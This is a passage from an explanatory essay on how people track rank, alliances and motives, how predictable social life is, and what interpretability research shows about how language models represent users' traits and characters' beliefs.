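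Students grouped speakers by sex even more strongly than by race, and this did not reduce their grouping by team. They seem to have had attention to spare, so the shirts probably didn't weaken grouping by race just by taking up attention.

The effect looks smaller in later work. Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014), in *Can race really be erased?*, repeated the race experiment online with 463 people, having published their plan in advance. Team shirts reduced grouping by race from 0.53 to 0.40. The effect, measured as a difference between the two conditions, was 0.09, compared with 0.18 and 0.28 in the original pairs of experiments. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were only 1.82 times as likely if the effect was real as if it was not, which is very weak evidence. An earlier attempt by David Johnson and Joseph Cesario had produced a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically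 significant.

Researchers also have to correct for chance, because a student who picks the wrong speaker has only one other person of the right race and team to choose from, but two people in each of the other categories. *Correcting for base rates in multidimensional “Who said what?” experiments* (2018) found a fault in the usual correction and recommends adding up the errors for each dimension before correcting for chance.

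Pietraszewski (2021), in *The correct way to test the hypothesis that racial categorization is a byproduct...*, pointed out a more basic flaw in the original experiment. Both versions had racially mixed teams, so comparing them showed the effect of adding coloured shirts. Testing the hypothesis required comparing mixed teams with no teams at all. More than a thousand papers had cited the experiment without anyone noticing the flaw.

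He ran the missing comparison with 396 students. In the baseline condition, people in the same coloured shirts made similarly hostile remarks, but nothing suggested that they belonged to teams. Students ignored the shirts and grouped speakers strongly by race (0.75). When the shirts marked mixed teams, grouping by race fell to 0.53 for football and 0.49 for basketball. Grouping by sex was 0.80 at baseline, 0.82 for football and 0.71 for basketball. When the shirts stayed visible during the memory test, grouping by race disappeared and grouping by sex fell to 0.62. This result probably exaggerates the effect, because students could match a statement to a shirt without remembering the speaker.

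Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014), in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, found that cooperation across racial lines reduced grouping by race even without open hostility or team colours. It did not affect grouping by sex.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that people track alliances without being asked to, and that they rely less on race when it stops predicting alliances. They are weaker evidence that an evolved mechanism is responsible, because a general tendency to drop cues that are no longer useful would also reduce grouping by race. Under that explanation, grouping by sex might persist because sex still predicts many other things. The experiments also measure only how people sort strangers in memory over a few minutes, so they are far from showing that mixed teams would end prejudice.

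### How little it takes to make a side

Henri Tajfel and colleagues (1971) tested whether people would favour their own group even when, unlike the basketball teams, it had no history of conflict. They showed paintings by Klee and Kandinsky to 48 schoolboys in Bristol and told each boy which painter's admirers he belonged with, but they had assigned the groups at random. Each boy then divided points worth money between pairs of other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He could not give himself any points.

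One sheet offered a boy 13 ways to award points to two others, one from his own group and one from the other group. At one end, the boy from his own group got 7 points and the boy from the other group got 1. In the middle, both got 13. At the far end, the boy from his own group got 19 and the other got 25, the most either could get. But boys tended to favour choices nearer the first end, which gave their own group fewer points while keeping it ahead.

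Tajfel and John Turner attributed such results to group loyalty. They argued that people get part of their self-esteem from their groups, so they want those groups to compare well with others. Toshio Yamagishi suggested instead that participants expect favours in return. Each boy received points as well as giving them, and might have assumed that members of his group would look after one another.

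The two explanations make different predictions when nobody can return a favour. David Karp, Yamagishi and colleagues (1993) told some participants that the experimenter would pay them a fixed amount, whatever the others decided, and these participants did not favour their own group. Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune (2008) later found that people gave more to a member of their own group only if the recipient would know they were in the same group.

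Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu (2014) combined the results of many experiments on cooperation. Participants favoured their own group by 0.42 standard deviations when their payoffs depended on one another's choices, and by 0.19 when they did not. Expected reciprocity therefore seems to explain much of the favouritism, but not all of it. It also doesn't readily explain why the boys in Tajfel's experiments accepted fewer points for their own group to keep it ahead of the other.

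The newcomer can use even a project team formed this morning as a clue to how people will vote. It should be a better clue if its members expect to need one another's support later.

### Do allies come before beliefs?

David Pinsof, David Sears and Martie Haselton (2023), in *Strange Bedfellows*, argue that allies are a better starting point than values for predicting political opinions. People usually start from values, reasoning that someone who cares about equality should support higher taxes on the rich and someone who respects authority should support the police. According to the paper's *alliance theory*, people choose political allies who resemble them, who share their friends and enemies, or whose success benefits them, and then adopt whatever beliefs help those allies.

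According to the theory, partisans excuse harm their allies cause and emphasise harm their allies suffer. They attribute their allies' successes to merit and their failures to circumstances, and do the reverse for rivals. The resulting beliefs need not follow from a shared principle. If business owners and religious traditionalists become allies for historical reasons, their supporters will come to favour both low taxes and restrictions on abortion, and find arguments that seem to connect the two positions.

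If this is right, people should apply a principle differently depending on whom it helps. Jeremy Frimer, Danielle Gaucher and Nicola Schaefer (2014) found this for obedience, which many psychologists had considered a conservative value. Conservatives were more in favor than liberals of obeying authorities such as military officers, but liberals were more in favor of obeying environmentalists, and the two groups hardly differed over politically neutral authorities such as office managers.

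Combinations of beliefs should also vary between countries with different alliances. Ariel Malka, Yphtach Lelkes and Christopher Soto (2019) examined surveys from 99 countries and found that the familiar pairing of cultural and economic conservatism was uncommon. People with right-wing views on culture more often had left-wing views on economics. This counts against the idea that one set of deep values produces both kinds of conservatism, although different values could still produce each.

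Experiments come closer to testing whether allies change people's beliefs. Geoffrey Cohen (2003) showed American students a generous or a strict welfare policy and told them which party supported it. Liberals favoured even the strict policy if they thought Democrats supported it, and conservatives favoured even the generous one if they thought Republicans did. Both groups mostly denied that their party had influenced them. Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) could tell people he favoured either. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position they heard he held.

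Voters who follow their party may still care more about values than loyalty. A voter with little time may reasonably treat their party's support as evidence that a policy fits their values. When John Bullock (2011) gave people more detail about policies, the content affected their opinions at least as much as the parties' positions did. Values may also determine who becomes an ally, since someone who cares about equality has a reason to side with disadvantaged groups.

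Alliance theory also risks becoming circular. If researchers identify people's allies by asking which groups they sympathise with, it is hardly surprising that the answers predict their political opinions. A stronger test would measure an alliance before an issue became political, then see whether people's views on it followed their allies or their own earlier principles.

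## How accurate are people, and how predictable is social life?

People track rank, motives and alliances almost without trying, but they may often be wrong. Before we can say that predicting these things is hard for machines, we need to know how accurately people predict them and how accurately anyone could with the same information.

### Judging rank and influence

First impressions of rank are better than guesswork. In *Who is the boss and who is not*, Schmid Mast and Hall (2004) photographed 48 university employees, each interacting with a co-worker. They asked 108 people to judge the relative status of the two people in each picture, and about 60 others to rate the employees individually. The viewers were able to judge status, and they relied more on cues that were more closely related to it. This kind of rank may be fairly easy to see, since a professor and an office assistant can differ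 in age and dress as well as bearing. A photograph also can't show whose proposal the others will adopt.

People judge their own status in a group quite accurately. Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2006) had members of face-to-face groups rate their own status and one another's. Self-ratings closely matched the group's ratings, and any errors tended to be underestimates. The researchers think people avoid overrating their status because groups dislike members who do. Those who overrated themselves were less well accepted, but groups may also give low status ratings to people they already dislike, which would make those people appear to overrate themselves.

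Other people's relationships are harder to judge. In a company of 36 employees, there are 1,260 possible pairings of someone who seeks advice with someone who gives it. David Krackhardt (1990) asked the employees of one such company, which sold and installed information systems, to describe the whole advice network, and compared their answers with what the people in each pair said. Employees who described the network more accurately received higher power ratings from their colleagues, even after Krackhardt allowed for their formal and informal positions. Accuracy about friendships was not linked to power ratings in this way.

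An accurate picture may help people gain power, but powerful people may also hear more about what is going on. Kilduff and Krackhardt, in *Interpersonal Networks in Organizations*, add that a person's power to act depends partly on how others perceive that person's relationships. If everyone at the supplier meeting wrongly believes that the engineer is close to the chief executive, the newcomer will predict the vote better by knowing about that belief than by knowing the truth.

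### Friends who aren't

People make mistakes even about their own friendships. In *Are You Your Friends' Friend*, Almaatouq, Radaelli and colleagues (2016) asked 84 students on a management course to score their closeness to every other student from 0 to 5, where 3 meant "friend". The students also predicted the scores they would get in return. They expected 94% of the people they called friends to call them friends too. Yet of the 775 pairs in which at least one student named the other as a friend, only 413 (53%) were pairs in which both did.

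Comparing those two percentages exaggerates the mistake, because one counts nominations and the other counts pairs. Each of the 413 mutual pairs contains two nominations and each of the other 362 contains one, so about 70% of nominations were reciprocated. Some of the mismatches may also be small, since a 3 answered by a 2 counts as a mismatch. Even so, 70% is well below 94%. In five other surveys at universities in America, Europe and the Middle East, between 34% and 53% of the friendships were mutual.

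Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that many one-sided friendships are aspirational, because people want to be friends with those of higher status, who can be choosier. The direction of a friendship also helps predict influence. In an exercise programme, participants became more active when a "buddy" who could see their progress considered them a friend, but there was no clear effect when only the participant considered the buddy a friend.

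### Catching liars

Sometimes the newcomer has to decide whether a signal, such as the mention of a doctorate, is a lie. *Accuracy of Deception Judgements* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, which reflects a tendency to believe what they hear.

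The typical message lasted 52 seconds, the judges had never met the speakers, and few judges had any incentive to get the answer right. The 54% is therefore a benchmark for judging strangers from a short recording. People usually don't have to judge this way. The newcomer, for example, could check the doctorate with the university.

Low accuracy could mean that people misread the evidence or that there is little evidence to read. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, separated these explanations by dividing accuracy into three parts:

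0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The 0.21 is the correlation between whether people are lying and whether others think they are, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The 0.36 measures how well a statistical model can predict lies from cues such as a lack of detail or an uncertain manner. The 0.63 measures how well the same cues predict whether people think someone is lying, and so how consistently people use them. The 0.93 measures how closely people's weighting of the cues matches the best weighting.

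Using these cues perfectly would therefore raise the correlation only from 0.21 to 0.36. In a review of 249 studies of other kinds of judgement, average accuracy was 0.56, largely because the cues were much more informative. The 0.93 may be too high, because it assumes that the model's errors in predicting lies are unrelated to its errors in predicting people's judgements. If lies resemble other subjects in this respect, the figure is between 0.73 and 0.86, and weak cues would still be the biggest problem.

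The calculation covers only cues that researchers thought to measure, so a machine might find better ones. But the models used from two to 38 cues, and those with more cues didn't predict lies any better.

People use better cues to detect lies than they think they do. They commonly say that liars avoid eye contact, but Hartwig and Bond found that eye contact was only weakly related to whom people judged to be lying. Seeming incompetent or ambivalent mattered much more.

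### Experience, feedback and acquaintance

Professional experience doesn't seem to make people better at catching liars. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar*, combined 108 studies and found that police officers, judges and psychologists had no advantage. Confidence was also unrelated to accuracy. In a later analysis, described in Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo looked for individuals who were unusually good at detecting lies. The best got about 75% right, no higher than the top score expected if that many people had guessed.

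Police officers may fail to improve because they seldom find out which of their judgements were wrong. Feedback does help with simpler tasks, such as learning who had more power in Kumaran's fictitious companies. The results on status and friendship also fit this explanation. Groups tend to let people know when they claim too much status, for instance by ignoring them, but hardly anyone is told that a classmate doesn't consider them a friend.

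Knowing someone well has mixed effects on how accurately people judge them. Hartwig and Bond describe a study of people in close relationships who couldn't reliably say when the other person was lying, although they felt more suspicious when watching a lie than a truth. But roommates and parents predicted the future of students' relationships better than the students themselves did. Knowing people well probably helps most when you don't badly want a particular answer.

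### The same songs in eight worlds

Even a perfect judge of people might not be able to predict what a group will do. Ideally, researchers would test how far this is true by running history several times from the same starting point. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did something close to this with pop music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006).

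In one experiment, 14,341 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The website assigned others at random to one of eight "worlds", in which they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the visitors who chose independently. In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among those visitors, so hits were bigger and failures worse, but different songs became hits in different worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, while almost any other result was possible. In a second experiment, the website listed the songs in order of popularity, which made success more unequal and harder to predict.

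A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose two songs start with one download each, and each new visitor downloads one of them, with probability proportional to its downloads so far. In the long run, the first song is equally likely to end up with any share from 0 to 100%. At the start, even someone who understands the process perfectly can do no better than predict 50%, with a typical error of 29 percentage points. But if the count reaches 14 to 6, the leading song's expected final share is 70%, with a typical error of 10 points.

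The experiment by Salganik and colleagues is convincing evidence of limits on the forecasts people could make at the start. Their conclusion that experts fail to predict hits because of inherent limits that no amount of skill or information can remove is a little too strong. The eight worlds had similar kinds of visitors, but the individuals and their order of arrival differed, so someone who knew exactly who would visit next and what they liked could have predicted better, although no real forecaster knows this.

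Prestige may build up in much the same way, because people take others' respect as a sign of whom to respect. If two equally good engineers join a company on the same day, nobody may be able to predict which one everyone will consult in five years, but the prediction should be much easier after a few months.

### Predicting how a child will do at school

Individual lives are also hard to predict. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used data from a long-running study of American families to predict six outcomes. These included a child's grades at 15 and whether the family had faced eviction. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple model that used four pieces of information about each family.

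*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest to predict children's grades. The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child's life up to age nine, and the grades of 2,121 children to learn from. The best entry scored 0.19, where 0 is no better than predicting the average for every child and 1 is predicting every grade perfectly. Its typical error was only about 10% smaller than the error from always guessing the average.

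It is harder to say which outcomes were more predictable. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that some outcomes were more common than others, with layoffs affecting 21% of families and evictions 6%, and that the simple models predicted some outcomes better than others.

Lundberg and colleagues divide the error in such predictions into two parts:

average squared error = irreducible error + learning error

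*Irreducible error* arises because people who look identical in the data turn out differently. A forecaster who misjudges the average result for such people adds *learning error*. Suppose half of a group of seemingly identical children get a grade average of 2 and the other half get 4. The best prediction for each child is 3, which is always off by 1, so the irreducible error, measured as the average squared error, is 1. A forecaster who predicts 2.5 is off by 0.5 for half the children and 1.5 for the rest. That raises the average squared error to 1.25, and the extra 0.25 is learning error.

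The researchers interviewed 40 of the families to find out where the errors came from. One girl's father had died unexpectedly after the last survey the teams could use. A boy whose predicted grade average was 3.15 got 1.75 in the one term when he attended his online school from the basement, where he often played video games. Another girl had told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the most negative answer available but greatly understated how badly they fought. The young people already knew their grades when they were interviewed, so hindsight may have shaped some of these explanations.

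"Irreducible" is a slightly misleading name, because a better survey question about mothers would have reduced this kind of error. However, collecting more facts about each child can make learning harder, since there are more possible patterns to consider. Surveying more children would reduce learning error but wouldn't help predict a father's death.

In the Challenge, accuracy depended much less on the method than on which family the teams were trying to predict. Current AI systems have much more background knowledge than the teams' methods did, which might reduce learning error. But they can't tell two children apart if they have exactly the same information about both.

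Predicting a child's grades six years ahead is very different from predicting this afternoon's vote on a supplier. Lundberg and colleagues expect predictions to be more accurate when they look only a day or so ahead, or when an earlier outcome is a good guide to the next one. Both conditions may hold for the supplier vote, especially if the same five people have voted on suppliers before.

### Why was the prediction wrong?

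Suppose the newcomer expects the vote to go three to two for the cheaper supplier, and it goes four to one against. The newcomer may have misjudged the evidence or lacked an important fact, or the result may have depended on something nobody could have foreseen. Researchers can test these explanations in different ways.

| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Human error | Give the same information to other people or to a statistical model, and see whether they predict better. |
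| Missing information | Add facts about each case, or more cases to learn from, and see whether the best predictions improve. |
| Real unpredictability | Repeat the situation from the same start, and see how much the results differ. |

These tests are more informative when they succeed than when they fail. If a model does no better than the newcomer, both may have missed the same pattern. If extra facts don't help, they may have been the wrong facts. Repeating the situation is the best test of unpredictability, but it is rarely possible outside an experiment. The usual substitute is to compare meetings that look alike, but if their results differ, the reason could be something unrecorded, such as a phone call.

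### How much better could a machine be?

When people are inaccurate at a task, a machine can match them more easily, but it may not be able to do much better. A lie detector would need to be right only 55% of the time to beat the average person judging strangers on video. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that *headroom*, the room for improvement above the best human performance, varies a great deal between tasks.

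At some tasks, AI has little room to outperform people because people already do nearly as well as possible. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a machine can't win more often than the best human players. Other tasks leave little room because they are too complex. Weather is chaotic, meaning tiny differences now can become large ones later, so Grace thinks AI probably can't predict it much further ahead than people can.

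Both reasons apply to parts of social life. People's judgements of their own status are already close to the group's, so there is little room to improve. Which of 48 new songs will become a hit is hard to predict, like the weather. Grace suggests that human behaviour in general might not be much more predictable than it is now.

Competitive tasks are different, because even a small advantage over an opponent can be valuable. Suppose a negotiator has to judge 100 times whether the other side is bluffing, gaining a point for each correct judgement and losing one for each mistake. A negotiator who is right 54% of the time will finish 8 points ahead on average, while one who is right 60% of the time will finish 20 points ahead. A modest gain in accuracy therefore makes the advantage two and a half times as large.

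The advantage may not last, since opponents can get better tools too, and people who know that someone is predicting them may change what they do. Grace points out that if both sides improve equally in a zero-sum contest, neither is better off. She imagines incredible AI prosecutors facing incredible AI defence lawyers, with trials turning out much as before.

Grace also expects a lot of headroom in tasks where people use inefficient methods or are limited by thinking time. Keeping track of alliances in a large organisation seems to be one of these tasks. A colleague who has worked with Ana for years may predict her vote as well as anyone could, but nobody has worked closely with everyone in a company of 10,000 people.

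## Why might this be hard for a machine, and how does a language model learn it?

A machine could easily remember every alliance in a company of 10,000 people, but it might be bad at working them out. People have given four main reasons to expect this. Social skill is very old, people use their own minds to predict others, much of the evidence never gets written down, and people change their behaviour when they know someone is predicting it.

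### Old skills and new ones

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or pass intelligence tests as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He argued that evolution has been improving perception and movement for about a billion years, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old and seems difficult only because people haven't mastered it. Moravec's paradox originally concerned perception and movement, but common statements of it also include social skills, such as judging people's motives, among the old abilities that should be hard for machines.

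The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for AI. Instead, AI researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, such as playing soccer or searching the web. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, like telling how bright an image is, and tasks that are hard for both, like identifying hit songs. Leaving those tasks out makes the paradox seem true.

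Narayanan also thinks the paradox predicts little. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until about 2012, when AI systems became much better at recognising objects. The main scientific ideas behind that breakthrough already existed when Moravec published his book.

Social prediction includes both neglected kinds of task. Some are easy for people and computers alike, such as remembering who voted with whom last year. Others may be hard for both, such as predicting which of two equally good engineers will become more respected. "Social skill" is therefore so broad a category that we can't learn much about it from the paradox.

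In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) defends a more careful version, in which a skill should be hard to automate if it is old and natural selection strongly favoured getting better at it. Basic communication is old, but being good at it brings little advantage when everyone else is bad at it, so selection did little to improve it. Erdil thinks that when selection has made nearly everyone good at a skill, the best performers are not much better than average, so people wrongly regard the skill as easy.

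If Humphrey was right about the ratchet, predicting rivals is old and valuable, so it should be hard to automate. Nearly everyone is bad at catching liars, yet Erdil's other test implies that selection has perfected the skill, because people differ very little in how well they do it.

Erdil also argues that genes can't contain most of what an adult brain knows. By his estimate, the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while describing all the brain's connections would take about 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. Genes can set up the brain's structure, its ways of learning and some basic instincts, but people have to learn the rest. This makes the evolutionary argument less worrying for AI developers, because a machine can learn from far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime.

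Forecasts about jobs have followed similar reasoning. In *The Future of Employment*, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne (2013) predicted that work requiring a lot of social intelligence, such as negotiation, persuasion and care, was unlikely to be automated within a decade or two. Computers still struggled to recognise emotions in real time and couldn't pass for human even in typed conversation, with no faces or voices to interpret.

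Ten years later, after ChatGPT arrived, Frey and Osborne revised the forecast in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They now thought AI might be able to do many social tasks that people can do remotely. Walmart was already using it to negotiate prices with some suppliers. They still expected people to keep work that depends on meeting in person and on long relationships, partly because language models "don't have bodies" and partly because firms wouldn't trust systems that make things up. Amazon, for example, gave its largest brands a human account manager and used AI to negotiate smaller contracts.

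The remaining obstacles in the revised forecast mostly concern trust and presence. A customer may insist on meeting a person even if a machine could predict exactly what they would say. The revision also suggested, wrongly, that language models might already be close to their limits in 2023.

### Using your own mind as a model

To guess whether Dev will mind that nobody consulted him about the supplier, the newcomer can imagine being left out, notice how it feels and assume that Dev would feel the same. According to *simulation theory* in philosophy, this is how people usually predict one another.

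Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has made a version of this argument about AI. Another person's brain is far too complicated to predict by working through its parts, but people can use their own, very similar brain as a model. An AI with a different kind of mind can't do this. If it imagined being left out, for example, it might find that it wouldn't care.

But people may not rely on simulation much. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes the main rival view, the "theory-theory", which holds that people learn a theory of how minds work, much as scientists learn theories about nature. Researchers have written such theories as networks of causes and effects. In the supplier meeting, for example, reading an email affects what someone believes about the price, and that belief affects their vote. A computer can use a network like this to predict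 a vote from a belief, or infer a belief from a vote, without having feelings of its own.

Simulation also works badly when the other person is unlike the one simulating them. A newcomer who hates conflict may expect Dev to keep quiet, even though Dev enjoys arguing. To correct for this, the newcomer needs to know how Dev differs from them, and a machine could use the same knowledge.

Yudkowsky himself gives another reply in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). People don't predict how a flint will chip by behaving like a flint. Being similar to something may help you predict it, but people predict many things that are nothing like them.

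### What people don't write down

Frey and Osborne thought chatbots failed in 2013 largely because people have a lot of "common sense" that they find hard to put into words. This was a serious problem when programmers had to supply the rules, but it is less serious for a system that learns from examples, because people's writing follows many rules that nobody has stated. Few people could say exactly how long to wait before reminding a manager about a request, but a system could learn it from the dates on many emails.

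Other evidence is never written down. The minutes of the supplier meeting won't record that two people exchanged a glance when the budget-holder spoke. Even a model that has learned what glances tend to mean can't interpret this one unless someone reports it. Developers can also train models on images, sound and video, which reduces the problem wherever there is a camera or microphone.

Some of the missing cues may not be very useful. Even someone who made perfect use of the cues to lying that researchers have measured would detect lies only moderately well. Missing a glance between allies could matter more than missing those cues.

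People also give misleading accounts of their motives, sometimes because they have deceived themselves. A model that took every stated reason at face value would predict people's actions poorly, even if it predicted their excuses well. But people also write about one another's motives, in gossip, biographies and court judgments. Much of this text also records what the person did next, so a model that takes the excuse at face value will predict the rest of the text less accurately. A model trained on such text will still have trouble with motives that nobody noticed.

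### When people know the prediction

Announcing a forecast can make it wrong. If the newcomer says that Carla will vote with Ana, Carla may vote the other way to show her independence.

Sometimes a forecaster can allow for the effect of a public forecast on what people do. Suppose people avoid a café when they expect it to be crowded, and the number who come is 90 minus half the number forecast. If the forecast is 90, 45 people come, but if it is 60, 60 people come. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that an election forecaster can always find a forecast that comes true, as long as a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in how people vote.

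Carla's vote does jump, because she has to vote one way or the other. If she is determined to prove the newcomer wrong, a prediction of her vote can be right only if it is kept private. An opponent can also choose at random to avoid being predictable. Nobody can expect to win more than a third of rock-paper-scissors games against someone who does this.

These limits apply to people as much as to machines, so they don't show that machines will be worse. But language models have a particular disadvantage, because the people who wrote their training text had already finished writing and couldn't react to the model's predictions. Transcripts of negotiations show people reacting to each other, but a model has to get practice with a live opponent from other training, such as games against people or other AI systems.

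### Learning about people from the next word

Next-word prediction can nevertheless teach a model a lot about people. Training works roughly like this:

1. The model reads part of a text and gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word.
2. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token.
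3. Gradient descent changes the numbers inside the model slightly, in the direction that would have made the error smaller.
4. The process continues over trillions of tokens.

Although none of these steps is specifically about people, people wrote most of the text, and their ranks, allies and motives affected what they wrote. A model that can guess those things will make smaller errors.

Suppose someone writes to their superior to ask for a late report. They could write "Would you possibly have time to send it today?" or "Send it today," and they choose the deferential version. For simplicity, treat each sentence as a single choice. The model's error is 0.22 if it gave the deferential version a probability of 0.8, and 1.61 if it gave it a probability of 0.2.

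Suppose half of all such emails go to superiors and half to subordinates, and writers use the deferential version 80% of the time with superiors and 20% with subordinates. The table compares three models.

| Model | Probability of deference to a superior | Probability of deference to a subordinate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores rank | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Uses rank correctly | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
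| Relies on rank too much | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

Training therefore favours a model that uses rank in its predictions. It also favours one that learns how often people ignore rank, since the overconfident model predicts less accurately than the one that doesn't use rank at all.

To predict the wording of an email, a language model may need only a shallow clue to the recipient's status, such as "Dear Professor" at the top. The inference is harder in an office where everyone uses first names and only an earlier message shows that the recipient approves the budget. Inferring alliances also helps with prediction. In the minutes of a meeting, a model that has inferred that Carla usually supports Ana can give a higher probability to "agreed" after Carla's name.

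Yudkowsky argues that predicting text can require more ability than writing it. For example, a web page might list the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The author only had to multiply, but a model predicting the primes from the product has to factorise it, which is much harder. Similarly, a person can make a mistake without any effort, but predicting which mistake they will make requires detailed information about them. A colleague who writes "great idea, as always" knows whether it is sarcastic, while the model has to infer this from information about the colleague and the recipient.

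A model also has to predict text by many kinds of author. An intern may be able to write an email without understanding how directors talk to each other, but a model trained on emails from both interns and directors will make smaller errors if it learns how both groups communicate. So learning from human writing doesn't automatically limit a model to the social skill of any one writer.

Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected that this shows only that *perfect* prediction is harder than being human. A model can predict text fairly well without factorising large numbers or identifying every sarcastic remark. They are right about what training guarantees, but the main point still holds, because a model with human skill can still reduce its errors by improving.

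Yudkowsky also concludes that models probably don't think as people do, because their task is different and harder. That conclusion is less certain. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that "next-token predictor" describes what training rewards, not how the system thinks. In the same sense, people are predictors of what they will see and hear next. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out how it makes its predictions.

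### Looking inside the models

As a model reads, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can train a simple program, a *probe*, to read information from them. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. This seemed to show that the model contained a *human model*, something inside an AI system that lets it predict people's beliefs, preferences and behaviour.

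Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gave the same task to a program that used no language model and saw only which words and groups of letters appeared in the conversations. It was about as accurate as the probes, scoring 92% to 98%. The conversations came from AI systems playing particular kinds of users, so the wording revealed the answers. The probes' accuracy is therefore not good evidence that Llama had a model of its users, although Llama may have had one.

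Causal tests provide better evidence. Researchers change the activations and see whether the model's answers change as expected. They can copy activations from the model's processing of one text into its processing of another (*patching*), or shift them in a chosen direction (*steering*).

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used steering to study how three small models represented their users. After a conversation, they asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user. They then compressed the relevant activations into 128 numbers and inserted these into a second copy of the model that hadn't been given the conversation, so that it gave similar answers.

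To test whether the numbers mattered, the researchers shifted them from the average for one kind of user towards the average for another, such as from male to female. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78% of the answers to match the new kind of user, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. It also affected other behaviour, such as film recommendations. Changing the user's apparent intentions affected how often the model refused requests.

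The edits weren't very precise, since answers about other attributes also changed 37% of the time. Random changes had more effect in another of the models, altering 27% of answers. The study also measures how the models represent users, but not whether those representations are accurate. By default, all three models tended to represent the user as male, European and middle-income.

Other researchers have looked inside language models for representations of what characters in stories believe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Zhu and colleagues, who found that steering two small models along a direction changed how well the models did on false-belief tasks, including tasks the researchers hadn't used to find that direction. The models' representation of what was true in a story was fairly stable, but their representation of what a character believed could change with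 the wording of the prompt, even when the wording shouldn't have mattered.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how models answer questions about beliefs. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. One story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the correct answer is coffee. In a second story, the correct answer is tea, the first drink mentioned.

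The researchers copied activations from the end of the second prompt into the same place in the first. When they used a late layer of Llama-3-70B, the model answered "tea", so that layer already contained the answer. When they used a middle layer, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both questions. The middle layer seems to have contained something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the story it was reading. This would be hard to explain if the model had just memorised answers. However, the researchers studied only simple stories that the model already answered correctly.

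The same method can test whether models have a specialised mechanism for beliefs. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, gave Qwen2.5-14B three kinds of problem:

- **Beliefs:** Alice sees a food truck, which then moves while she is away. Where will she look for it?
- **Photographs:** Someone photographs the truck before it moves. Where does the photograph show it?
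- **Computer code:** A program copies a list and then changes the original. What does the copy contain?

Each problem has one version in which the belief, photograph or copy is out of date and one in which it isn't. The researchers patched each of the model's 1,920 *attention heads*, the parts that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. One set of heads tracked whether something was out of date, and largely the same heads did so for all three kinds of problem. A mostly separate set in later layers retrieved the answer.

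They then steered the heads that tracked outdated beliefs. A direction taken from the photograph problems changed the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than one taken from the belief problems. A direction taken from the code had 75% as much effect. The transfer was weaker, between 23% and 68%, when they steered answers about photographs or code.

People's brains seem to work differently, since the temporoparietal junction responds more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. But this comparison isn't exact, because brain scans measure activity while patching measures effects on answers. Sahin and colleagues also can't rule out that the model has additional mechanisms that handle only beliefs. Still, their results are good evidence that a machine can solve a classic test of theory of mind largely with general-purpose parts.

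According to *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), language models may also use some of the same mechanisms to understand beliefs as they use to understand hints and other indirect language. On rank, however, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) concludes that models respond to explicit instructions about who has authority, but without the deeper social reasoning that people use.

### What later training changes

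A *base model* has learned only to predict text. If you ask it who will win the supplier vote, it may respond with another question, because questions often come in lists. Developers therefore train it further to follow instructions, give answers that people prefer and reason correctly, which makes its knowledge of people much easier to use. Zhu and colleagues also found signs that models with this training represent beliefs more reliably.

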